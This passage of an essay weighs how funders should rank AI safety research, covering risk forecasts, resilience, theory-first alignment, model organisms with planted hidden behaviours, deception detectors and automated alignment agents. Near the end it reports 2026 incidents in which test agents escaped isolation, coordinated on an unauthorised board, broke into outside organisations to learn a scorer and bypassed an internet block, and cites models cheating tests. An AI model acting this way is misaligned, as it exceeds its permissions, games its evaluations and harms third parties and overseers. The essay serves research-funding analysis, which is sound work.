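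Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, is meant to keep the S-process and add more funders. Anyone who gives at least $100,000 this year can join and either follow any mix of evaluators or bring their own (Zvi 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*). Funders who like the same project split the cost. Evaluators, who will include Zvi, earn 2% of the money that goes through them, which pays for their time but also rewards them for telling funders what they want to hear. The first round should distribute about $20 million, with recommendations due around 23 October 2026.

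## Whether to favour research that can be tested now

A funder with a varied portfolio still has to decide what justifies including a project. Some people want evidence from past harms or from measurable failures in today's AI systems. Others think this rule steers money away from preventing the disaster the research is meant to address. The choice matters a lot. For example, the expert survey asked about "measurable" progress within two years, which suited tests of dangerous abilities better than theory.

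### The missing reference class

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in July 2024 that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe. Their essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, appeared in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

People usually justify a probability by counting past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's chance of a crash from the records of similar drivers, and forecasters call such a set of cases a reference class. Choosing the class always takes judgment, but for car crashes the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For human extinction caused by AI, people have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether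 anybody will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact that caused a global catastrophe, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones, because the same physics governs both. No such law connects small AI failures to large ones.

That leaves the judgment of experts, who disagree enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that lasted months and paid participants for persuading each other. These were their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100:

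| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good record on ordinary events is weak evidence of skill at predicting rare ones. Suppose two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and those probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. One reports them exactly. The other never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Under a common scoring rule, the first forecaster would need on the order of a hundred million predictions to have a 95% chance of the better score.

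That figure is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%, somewhat more than a thousand would be enough. A tournament of such questions could expose this kind of exaggeration, but it couldn't show that skill at predicting, say, rare floods carries over to AI.

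Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anybody who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster is better off rounding up. They acknowledge reasons why forecasters might guess too low, but set them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict people's freedom.

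Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe, and allow that forecasts may help private decision makers. A research grant restricts hardly anyone's freedom, so a foundation doesn't owe the public the same justification as a government that bans a product. But the estimates are no more reliable when a foundation uses them. When a funder compares two projects that address the same hazard, the overall chance of catastrophe often cancels out, though the way it divides between routes, such as scheming and theft, does not. There is no reference class for that division either, and I think this is the most serious problem the objection raises for a ranking.

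In reply, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus argued in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that if forecasters write down probabilities, people can see over time who predicts AI progress well. This is true of progress, which people can check. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but promotes ways to quantify uncertainty without asking experts for a probability.

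### Resilience as a funding aim

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that suit a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their overarching approach to catastrophic risk is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm, whatever its source.

The latest version is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson's argument that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such restrictions with the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, which worked to some extent because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck. The main techniques are public,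 and Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. Restrictions would delay the spread of new abilities by a few months at most, and a single breakthrough that made training cheaper could undo them.

Narayanan and Kapoor use cybersecurity as their model for resilience. On the early internet, worms caused billions of dollars in damage and 15-year-olds took down leading shopping sites. Defenders responded with rewards for people who report flaws, automated testing and faster repairs. Some of the testing tools have found flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Attackers could download them too, but defenders gained more because they had deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI to be painless, and say that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk.

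They apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. An attacker who gets instructions from a chatbot still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. Trusted experts can also try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, to find the gaps. These measures also help against attackers who don't use AI.

The essays rank policies rather than research grants, but the implications for grants are fairly clear. Research on automatic software repair, DNA screening, and AI's effects in real workplaces would rank higher, while work that depends on superintelligence arriving soon would rank lower. Less obviously, work on protecting a model's weights from theft would also rank lower, because a thief would gain little if a public model caught up within months.

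Resilience has also gained support among people who take loss of control seriously. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, kept loss of control among its priorities. It made societal resilience a fourth main area of research, alongside risk assessment, system development and control, because growing numbers of incidents show that prevention alone isn't enough.

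Their list also shows why an observed harm is not always the best subject for research. For AI-generated images of child abuse, the science is comparatively mature, and the main obstacle is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards that are hard to remove. More generally, existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. A funder might therefore reduce these harms more by paying for adoption than by paying for another study.

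A second difficulty is that the 2026 essay's detailed examples all concern misuse. A well-defended hospital is harder for either a criminal or a runaway AI system to attack, so resilience should help somewhat against loss of control. But resilience relies on people being able to recover, and in a true loss of control they can't. The essay doesn't explain how society would recover from that.

It is also impossible to avoid the disputed probability entirely. Suppose, with invented figures, that $10 million spent on securing hospitals and power grids saves $20 million in ordinary cyberattacks, and would save another $1 billion if an AI catastrophe happened. The same sum spent on alignment research saves $10 billion if the catastrophe happens and nothing otherwise. If P is the chance of the catastrophe, the two are worth the same when

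$20 million + P × $1 billion = P × $10 billion,

which gives P of about 0.22%. Below that, securing hospitals is the better choice, and above it alignment is. That threshold lies well inside the range that tournament participants gave even for extinction. A funder who insists on projects that pay off at negligible risk will pick the hospitals every time, and will be wrong if the risk is 3%. A reader who replied to Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point without the arithmetic. If the forecasts are unreliable, a policy should also do well when the risk is high.

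### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is difficult to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or even harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed. The report does not recommend a particular policy.

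According to the report, researchers have robust evidence about harms from AI-generated media and about cybersecurity weaknesses. Evidence about dangers that may come with future abilities is thinner, and comes from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. In February, the report judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas. By July, the Singapore document described behaviour that undermines human control as a major practical problem for safety testing and an early warning of loss of control. A funder who had waited for such behaviour to become a practical problem would only now be starting to support research on it.

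The dilemma is less evenly balanced for research grants than for laws, because a bad grant ends when the money runs out, while a bad law can stay in force for decades. A bad grant also uses up the time of scarce researchers, but waiting can do much more harm. If a safeguard takes five years to develop, and convincing evidence of the danger arrives two years before the disaster, a funder who waits for the evidence will get the safeguard three years after it happens.

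*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the available evidence favours some problems over others. Companies publish selectively. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what had gone wrong when its Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023. Researchers also prefer harms that are easy to measure. The paper cites a study which found that many tests meant to show whether AI systems are harmless mostly measured general ability. A long safe record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger's nine successful missions helped engineers to neglect the warnings before it broke apart in 1986.

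They think demanding more evidence can be a way to do nothing, and they quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The tobacco and fossil fuel industries paid for biased science and then argued that the facts were too uncertain to justify regulation. Green had helped with the tobacco industry's campaign and later regretted it.

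Casper and colleagues distinguish rules on what developers may do with AI from rules on how they go about it, such as registering large models, reporting incidents and letting outsiders assess risks. They list 15 measures of the second kind, and don't conclude that governments should regulate everything at once. A lack of evidence can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to hurry with reporting rules, because those produce it.

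A funder who applied this to research would favour projects that help people judge the next round of grants. Incident databases, independent audits and methods for measuring neglected harms would move up. Another benchmark for an already well-measured harm would move down, especially if the score mostly reflects general ability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that where it lists few open problems, the likely reason is that people don't yet understand the area well enough to say what the problems are. A funder who ranked areas by their number of documented problems would neglect these poorly understood areas.

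Opponents can reply that anyone could use this reasoning to defend an imaginary danger. Narayanan and Kapoor ask whether you would take seriously an 80% chance of an alien landing if you had seen no evidence for it. Historical cases don't settle the dispute, because each side picked its own. One side cites tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, where the warnings were right, though by 1965 researchers could already count the deaths from smoking. Narayanan and Kapoor cite encryption software, which the US government tried to restrict on the grounds that it would help criminals communicate in secret. Courts and later officials undid the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible. To learn how often early warnings are right, somebody would have to count the false alarms as well.

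Both sides are also accused of bias. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the 17 people who wrote a leading call for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI safety researchers exaggerate the danger partly to show loyalty to their community. A funder therefore has good reason to ask who produced the evidence for a proposal, even when that evidence supports what she already believes.

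### Proofs before superhuman systems

Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026, goes much further in arguing against waiting. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, the mathematician Daniel Murfet, and colleagues from the institute's alignment team and the research group Timaeus. They think superintelligence could arrive within a few years and that, before it is trained, experiments at AI companies probably won't have shown that it will be safe.

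Some people oppose favouring research that can be tested now because experiments cover situations researchers control, such as training and tests, while the danger lies in long tasks out in the world. AI companies' safety methods often work, but nobody can explain when they will stop working. More tests help only up to a point. Suppose a system performs a million tasks a day. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a million tasks, researchers would need about three million test tasks without a failure. Even then, the system could still fail almost once a day. This assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones and that the system doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

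Resolution looks for theoretical reasons to expect safe behaviour. The strongest kind it pursues is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that a training method reduces the chance of unsafe behaviour to a tolerable level if quantities such as training time and data are large enough. Such proofs exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to change that. Instead, it wants to prove results under simplifying assumptions about training, then run experiments to bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

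The founders list five areas that they are excited about, of which they will start with some:

- Scalable oversight, which is about supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors, for instance through debate between two copies of a model.
- Learning theory, the mathematics of how training shapes a network. This includes singular learning theory, the speciality of Timaeus.
- Heuristic arguments, which try to work out what a model knows and to estimate the chance of very rare behaviour.
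- Game theory, including how to design rules that lead self-interested systems to behave well.
- Personas, the simple patterns that may underlie a model's behaviour.

The founders want these areas in one organisation because a partial success in one might fill a gap in another. For example, theorists might prove that honesty is the best strategy in a debate, but the proof is no use if practical training never reaches that strategy. Learning theory could show whether it does. The founders also plan to have AI systems do much of the research, and think theory will help to filter out bad ideas. They roughly estimate that a proof is worth a thousand experiments and an incomplete proof is worth hundreds.

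If Resolution is right, work on complexity theory, learning theory and game theory would rank higher. This includes the study of how training algorithms reach their solutions, which came last in the expert survey. Testing current models for bad behaviour and then patching it would rank lower, unless the tests also check a theory. Experiments would still be important, because the founders expect their proofs to cover only toy versions of real systems.

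The founders admit that every one of their bets could fail, but gave no date or result at which they would drop one. Their own reasoning suggests some signs of failure:

- The safe outcomes exist on paper but practical training can't reach them.
- The assumptions behind the proofs stay too far from how companies really train models.
- AI-written research looks convincing and contains mistakes that nobody catches.
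- Frontier companies train their models the same way as before. The founders say that no theory-focused nonprofit has changed this yet.
- The results arrive after superintelligence does.

They would not count finding only obstacles as failure. They say they would then warn publicly that alignment is hard, which is one reason they stayed outside the AI companies. That is reasonable, but it makes it hard for the research to count as a failure. A funder could agree with them in advance on which negative results would be useful. Companies would learn much more from a proof that a whole class of methods can't work than from a list of failed attempts.

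The mathematical objection is that an asymptotic guarantee may be useless at any scale people can reach. Suppose a proof showed that the chance of unsafe behaviour is at most 1,000/√n, where n is the number of human judgments used in training. Developers would need a trillion judgments to lower the bound to 0.1%. The true risk might be far lower than the bound, but confidence in that would again come from experiments.

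Narayanan and Kapoor would raise a different objection. Another essay in their index compares making a model that nobody can misuse to making a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A proof that a model does what its user intends would not protect anyone from a user with bad intentions, so Resolution's success would not be enough.

### What the two sides share

The people in this dispute have more in common than their rankings suggest. Kapoor and Casper both belonged to the writing group for the international report, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor as supporters of the evidence-based approach they criticise, but Narayanan and Kapoor call reducing uncertainty a "first-rate policy goal". Their 2026 essay says both sides agree on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, all of which overlap with the 15 measures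 that Casper and colleagues propose. An undecided funder could therefore safely start with incident reporting and independent audits.

Both sides also distrust current tests. In the international report, Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", because test results before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss exam-style benchmarks as a guide to what AI will do at work, and Resolution's founders doubt that any test of a weaker system can establish whether a stronger one is safe.

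People can agree on policy for opposite reasons. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls it deeply wrong to think that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs, but says Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct. Someone who expects AI to be very dangerous also has reason to want better defences.

The main remaining disagreement is about how soon AI will become far more capable than people, and whether anyone will be able to control it then. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) describes what Kapoor's side shares with *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Both sides expect AI to remain mostly a normal tool unless strong artificial general intelligence emerges. They also expect AI systems to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029.

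People can check that prediction, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this sort because skill at predicting AI milestones can be measured. A funder who leans towards resilience could decide now to move money into theory if AI systems handle routine work reliably before 2029. But theoretical research is slow and there might not be enough time left for it by then, so she would have to keep funding some theorists in the meantime.

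## Whether findings from present systems hold for more capable ones

Researchers can experiment only on AI systems that exist, but the catastrophe they fear would come from systems that don't exist yet. Safety research therefore helps only if its findings transfer, meaning that they still hold on other systems, especially more capable ones. Resolution's founders are doubtful enough about transfer that they look for proofs instead. But for many methods, researchers can already check transfer by repeating an experiment on a larger model, a newer one, or one whose faults nobody introduced deliberately.

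### Four kinds of transfer

A result can fail to carry over in several ways, and passing one kind of retest is no guarantee of passing another.

| Transfer | What has to hold | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Across models | The result also appears in models from other developers | Repeat the experiment on several model families without readjusting the method |
| Across sizes | The result survives as models grow | Repeat it on several sizes, predict the result for a larger one, then check |
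| From artificial to natural faults | A method that finds or fixes a planted fault also works on one that arose by accident | Use the method on ordinary models and confirm its findings some other way |
| From laboratory to deployment | Models behave in use as they did in tests | Predict before release how often a fault will appear, then compare with records of real use |

Size is only a rough measure of a model's ability, because a newer small model can outperform an older large one. The last two kinds are the hardest to test, because testing them requires a model with a known fault that nobody introduced on purpose, or access to records that companies keep private.

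In a call for proposals that closed in 2025, Open Philanthropy described tests of AI abilities as closer to snapshots than guides to future development. It invited research on how abilities change with model size and later improvements, and on whether a change that shows up in one test also shows up in others. It required new tests of dangerous abilities to have "construct validity", meaning that high scores must go with strong real-world performance and low scores with poor performance. It acknowledged that this is often hard to assess, and settled for favoring tasks that resemble professionals' work and are bottlenecks on the way to a catastrophe. It offered grants of $200,000 to $5 million for six months to two years.

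### Models with a planted fault

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) points out that when a model misbehaves by accident, researchers often don't know the full extent of the fault. They can't score a detection method without knowing the right answer, so they train a model to have a particular fault and test which people or methods can find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people.

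For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models from an open model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations that displayed it and through invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, which produced four models for each behaviour.

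An investigating agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about its secret, and the team counted the run as a success if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58% with the best added tool, which uses a second model to write many varied openings for the suspect model to continue.

How the team planted the fault mattered more than which tool the agent used. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest version and 22.2% on the hardest. On the hardest, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than plain chat. A funder who had seen results only from the easiest version would have thought several of these tools worth developing. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which version most resembles a future model with a fault that arose naturally, and they recommend testing on many kinds. They also warn that training on one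 narrow behaviour changes a small and readable part of a network, so natural faults may be harder to find.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way a model is trained affects how easily its quirks can be detected. It used 61 small models of about one billion parameters with harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. The team used seven training methods and adjusted them until the versions of each quirk showed it about equally often, so that a stronger quirk couldn't explain easier detection. Four techniques for reading a model's internals still gave very different results depending on the training method. The most realistic method, which mixed the quirk into the developer's original training data instead of adding it at the end, often produced the models that were hardest to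 read. The team also used the quirky models to train fresh ones with the same quirks, and the techniques usually did far worse on these.

Planted faults can also be too hard to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 models that hide a rule for a decision such as whether to buy a car. The training had damaged the models, which scored only 86% of the original model's mark for chat quality and 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. The researchers then retrained the models with a method that did less damage. One tool they reran, which reads off the words a network is tending towards partway through its calculation, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

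A detection tool can score well because clumsy training to plant a fault left obvious traces, or badly because that training broke the model. Funders should be wary of any ranking of tools based on a single set of faulty models, but they can still use such tests to reject weak proposals. If a tool works on one kind of planted fault and fails on three others, funders have little reason to expect it to work on a natural one.

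Researchers also use planted faults to develop repairs, but the evidence here conflicts. Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security holes, can make it misbehave in many unrelated ways, which is called emergent misalignment. If bad training always pushed models in the same internal direction, one correction might fix them all. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that three separately trained faulty models had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes.

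But in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), researchers took a correction from a model trained on insecure code and applied it to the same base model trained on bad medical advice. This increased misalignment, while a correction from the medical model itself reduced it. The results may be compatible, because two of the three models that moved together had been trained on medical and financial material, which are more similar to each other than to computer code. Either way, a repair that works on one planted fault can make another worse, so a funder should ask for a test on faults with quite different origins.

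### Retests on larger and newer models

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested an oversight method on five models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters and found that it worked better on larger ones. The method addresses the tendency of judges giving human feedback to reward lies that sound right. Researchers train a lie detector on the model's internal activity and send the answers it flags to a slower, more reliable judge. The other answers go to a faster, less reliable judge. The experiment simulated this second judge as preferring an undetected lie to the truth about 73% of the time.

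A larger model gives the detector more information but may also become better at exploiting its gaps, so undetected deception could have risen or fallen with model size. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception after training fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest.

The largest model's rate is still 14%, or one answer in seven, and the trend only loosely predicts the next model's rate. If the rate keeps falling by the same number of points for every tenfold increase in size, a model ten times larger would be at about 6%. If it keeps falling by the same proportion, that model would be at 10%. Both projections fit the two end points equally well. When the detector was trained on material unlike the task, it could also flag so many honest answers that the method became impractical, and larger models may not fix this.

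Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, studied a related kind of detector and at first found the opposite trend. On familiar material, the detectors were almost perfect at all four sizes of one model family. They performed much worse when the model wrote in a different style, and the drop was greatest for the largest model. But detectors trained on more varied writing recovered at both sizes that Kumar retested, even on styles absent from their training data. The apparent effect of size came from narrow training data, so an experiment that changes only the size can make a method look worse, or better, than it is.

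Kumar's other finding is more worrying. To get examples of deception, the experiment instructed models to lie, but in one dataset 29–41% of the supposed lies may not have been lies, because the model gave the correct answer anyway. The detectors scored just as well on those answers, so they may have been detecting the instruction to lie. Kumar leaves open whether they would catch a model that deceives without being told to.

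Other encouraging results come from a small range of model sizes. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that cut average safety errors by about 16 to 30 percentage points at all five sizes tested, but the largest model had only 14 billion parameters. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) describes adding reflections on safety to the text from which a model first learns language, which gave the lowest rate of successful attacks at every size from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. On a separate task, telling safe material from unsafe, the usual approach of adding safety training at the end still did worse but improved rapidly as the models grew. The new method's lead may therefore shrink at larger, untested sizes, and a funder who paid for it would be relying on that not happening.

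Comparisons of finished models don't yield a simple rule about size either:

- *aiXamine* (2026) found that safe behaviour levels off at around 4 billion parameters, and that the developer's choice of safety training matters more than size.
- *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found no consistent link between size and safety. In most families of open models, the larger ones were more vulnerable to attack.
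- *The Granularity Gap* (2026) measured sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, in two generations of Google's Gemini. In generation 2.5 the larger model was worse, at 1.94 against 1.71. In generation 3.0 it was slightly better, at 1.46 against 1.53.

Anyone who had extrapolated from Gemini 2.5 would have predicted the wrong sign for the next generation. If developers' training choices matter this much, how well a method works on future models depends partly on choices that companies haven't made yet, so a smooth trend across today's models can break.

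### Fixes devised by AI agents

Retesting takes a lot of work, and AI agents can now do some of it. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and susceptibility to some attacks with little human help.

A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reported an experiment in which nine copies of its model Claude worked on the harder problem of how a weak model can usefully train a stronger one. The weak model stands in for people and the strong one for a future AI system. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as it could. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

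Anthropic then tested whether the results carried over. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on coding, and it produced no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model. Anthropic attributes this partly to having tried a single idea in a simple trial, but also warns that the agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and data they have. A funder who had seen only the earlier score of 0.97 would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

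In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner built those checks into the experiment. The study covers ten failures that others already knew how to measure, including deception, sycophancy, invented facts and cheating on a task's scoring. For each failure, five AI agents searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a small model for about half an hour and submitted it for scoring. They could see one another's results and repeated the cycle for up to 48 hours.

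Each failure had three to five tests. On each test, the team measured the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed, and the method's score was the geometric mean of those shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third would therefore score zero, although its ordinary average would be 53%. The team disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. It also banned the agents from training on test data or on a stronger model's answers.

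The agents found useful methods for all ten failures, and closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The researchers then checked three kinds of transfer:

- On a further test that the agents never saw, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- On models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, the method chosen for testing kept its gain.
- In Petri, an auditing tool that puts a model through simulated conversations, the method beat the untrained model on almost every failure and length of conversation.

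When the agents worked towards only one test, the gain didn't generalise. For funders, several measures of the same failure may therefore be more useful than one measure with a bigger sample.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the ideas covered, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents because only they could try again, and because their result is the best of about 150 scored methods, which inflates it by luck. The size of their lead also depends on whether averages or best methods are compared. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on average while six researchers' ideas averaged 20%, but that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

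Some experiments give partial evidence on whether findings will hold for the more capable systems that funders worry about. The deception fix started on a model with 2 billion parameters and also worked on one with about 9 billion. The largest model in the lie-detector experiment was 45 times the size of that 9-billion-parameter model. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues had one commercial model, Claude Sonnet 5, choose training data for an early version of a slightly more capable one, Claude Opus 4.8, taken before most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version had closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 72% for the released model. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples.

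This result is impressive, but it is weaker evidence of transfer than the rest of the study. Petri was an independent check in the main experiments because nobody had used it to select a method. Here the agents worked towards the Petri score itself, so some of the 65% of the gap they closed may come from fitting the audit. The new version left 35% of the gap, compared with 28% for the released model. The researchers also didn't check whether the gains survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which companies may well do afterwards.

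### The pull of problems that are easy to grade

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Finding a method that raises a test score is crisp, while judging whether the test measures what matters is fuzzy. In many sciences, later experiments expose a bad judgment, but in AI safety, people might discover that an optimistic judgment was wrong only after releasing a dangerous system.

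The four researchers worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, and one, Geoffrey Irving, later helped to found Resolution, so he has a stake in work that is hard to grade. Still, the two Anthropic studies support part of their argument. Anthropic says it chose the April problem because it has a single, objective measure of success, and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. Chen and colleagues say their approach doesn't cover supervising systems that outperform their supervisors or getting a model to report what it knows. The approach also doesn't help with failures too new or too rare to have a test.

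Chen and colleagues estimate that one agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. If five agents all ran for the 6.4 hours it took to beat the best human idea, they cost about $130, not counting the computers that trained the models. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200. A funder who ranks projects by progress per dollar, and measures progress by test scores, will now rate gradable work even higher.

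This doesn't mean she should give it more money. If $130 buys what used to cost $1,200, a fixed set of gradable problems needs a smaller budget, and skilled people can move to questions that agents can't score. But students might instead choose problems on which an agent can give them a publishable result in a week, and reviewers might come to expect scores from everybody.

Neither study shows people leaving the harder problems. Someone could check whether they are by repeating Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers, but sorting the papers by whether a public test could have scored the result. Until then, funders could set aside a fixed share of their money for work that such tests can't score and judge it by other means, so that cheap agents don't change the balance by accident.

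No score measures how well someone chooses between research directions. Bowkis and colleagues list this choice among the tasks that are hard to supervise, along with combining evidence from studies that share assumptions, such as ten studies that all use planted faults.

### The 2026 break-ins as a precursor

Some evidence about transfer came from an unplanned incident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the main motive seemed to be to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

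Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. In September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a block on internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

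These events are precursors, smaller events that include some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. The agents left their assigned area, acted on systems belonging to others, and in the Hugging Face case worked together without permission. The incidents bear on at least three claims made for safety research.

Audits before release can find serious faults, but they can also miss them. Anthropic wrote that its audits had given no warning of misalignment as severe as what appeared in deployment. This is direct evidence that those audits' findings about those models didn't carry over from the laboratory to deployment. It doesn't show that auditing is useless, and Anthropic has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve within the rules. But tests based on a past incident are best at detecting the same behaviour again.

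The incidents mildly support the assumption that small laboratory failures are a guide to larger ones. In May, before the break-ins became public, Bowkis and colleagues cited a finding that Claude Opus 4.7, given impossible coding tasks, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. Attacking an outside website to learn about a scorer looks like a more serious version of the same behavior. Laboratory tests had shown the tendency, but nobody had worked out how far a model with hacking tools and an internet connection would take it. The case for research on the step from small cheating to real damage is now much stronger.

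Safety plans that use copies of a model to check each other often assume that the copies fail separately. Of the 1,200 agents, 700 joined the attack. If each had independently had a 5% chance of joining, about 60 would have joined, and 700 would have been practically impossible. Either most copies shared a strong tendency to join, or they influenced one another, which the message traffic makes likely. Both possibilities are bad for plans that assume separate failures, and both mean that a funder should count the 700 agents as one incident.

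The incidents are much weaker evidence about the chance of a catastrophe. The agents had been assigned hacking tasks, so the events are a poor guide to what the same models would do with a company's accounts. No published report describes an organisation permanently losing control of anything. The yearly chance of a catastrophe by this route is the number of such precursors in a year multiplied by the chance that one of them leads to a catastrophe. With an invented figure of four precursors a year, the yearly chance is about 0.04% if one in 10,000 leads to a catastrophe, and about 4% if one in 100 does. Engineers can estimate the second factor for a nuclear reactor because they know how the plant works, but nobody knows it for AI to within a factor of a hundred.

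The clearest response to the incidents came from a developer, Anthropic, which changed its own testing. It is unclear whether any outside funder has changed its priorities because of them. Coefficient Giving helped to launch the institute for mathematical AI safety in September, but the date alone doesn't show that the break-ins prompted the grant, and large grants usually take months to prepare. Convincing evidence would be a funder's statement that it had moved money, with the amount and the reason, or a new call for proposals that named the incidents.

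### A check before funding

Funders can't determine whether a finding will hold for systems that don't exist, but they can use a four-step check to avoid paying for research that would fail on existing systems.

1. Write down the assumption that must hold for the research to matter on a more capable system. If the applicant can't name one, ask what result would make them abandon the project.
2. Decide which kind of transfer it involves: across models, across sizes, from artificial to natural faults, or from laboratory to deployment.
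3. Find the cheapest test on existing systems that could prove the assumption wrong, and agree in advance what counts as failure.
4. Pay for that test first, and release the rest of the money if the assumption survives.

Here is how the first three steps might go for some of the research in this section:

| Research | Assumption | Cheapest test that could break it |
|---|---|---|
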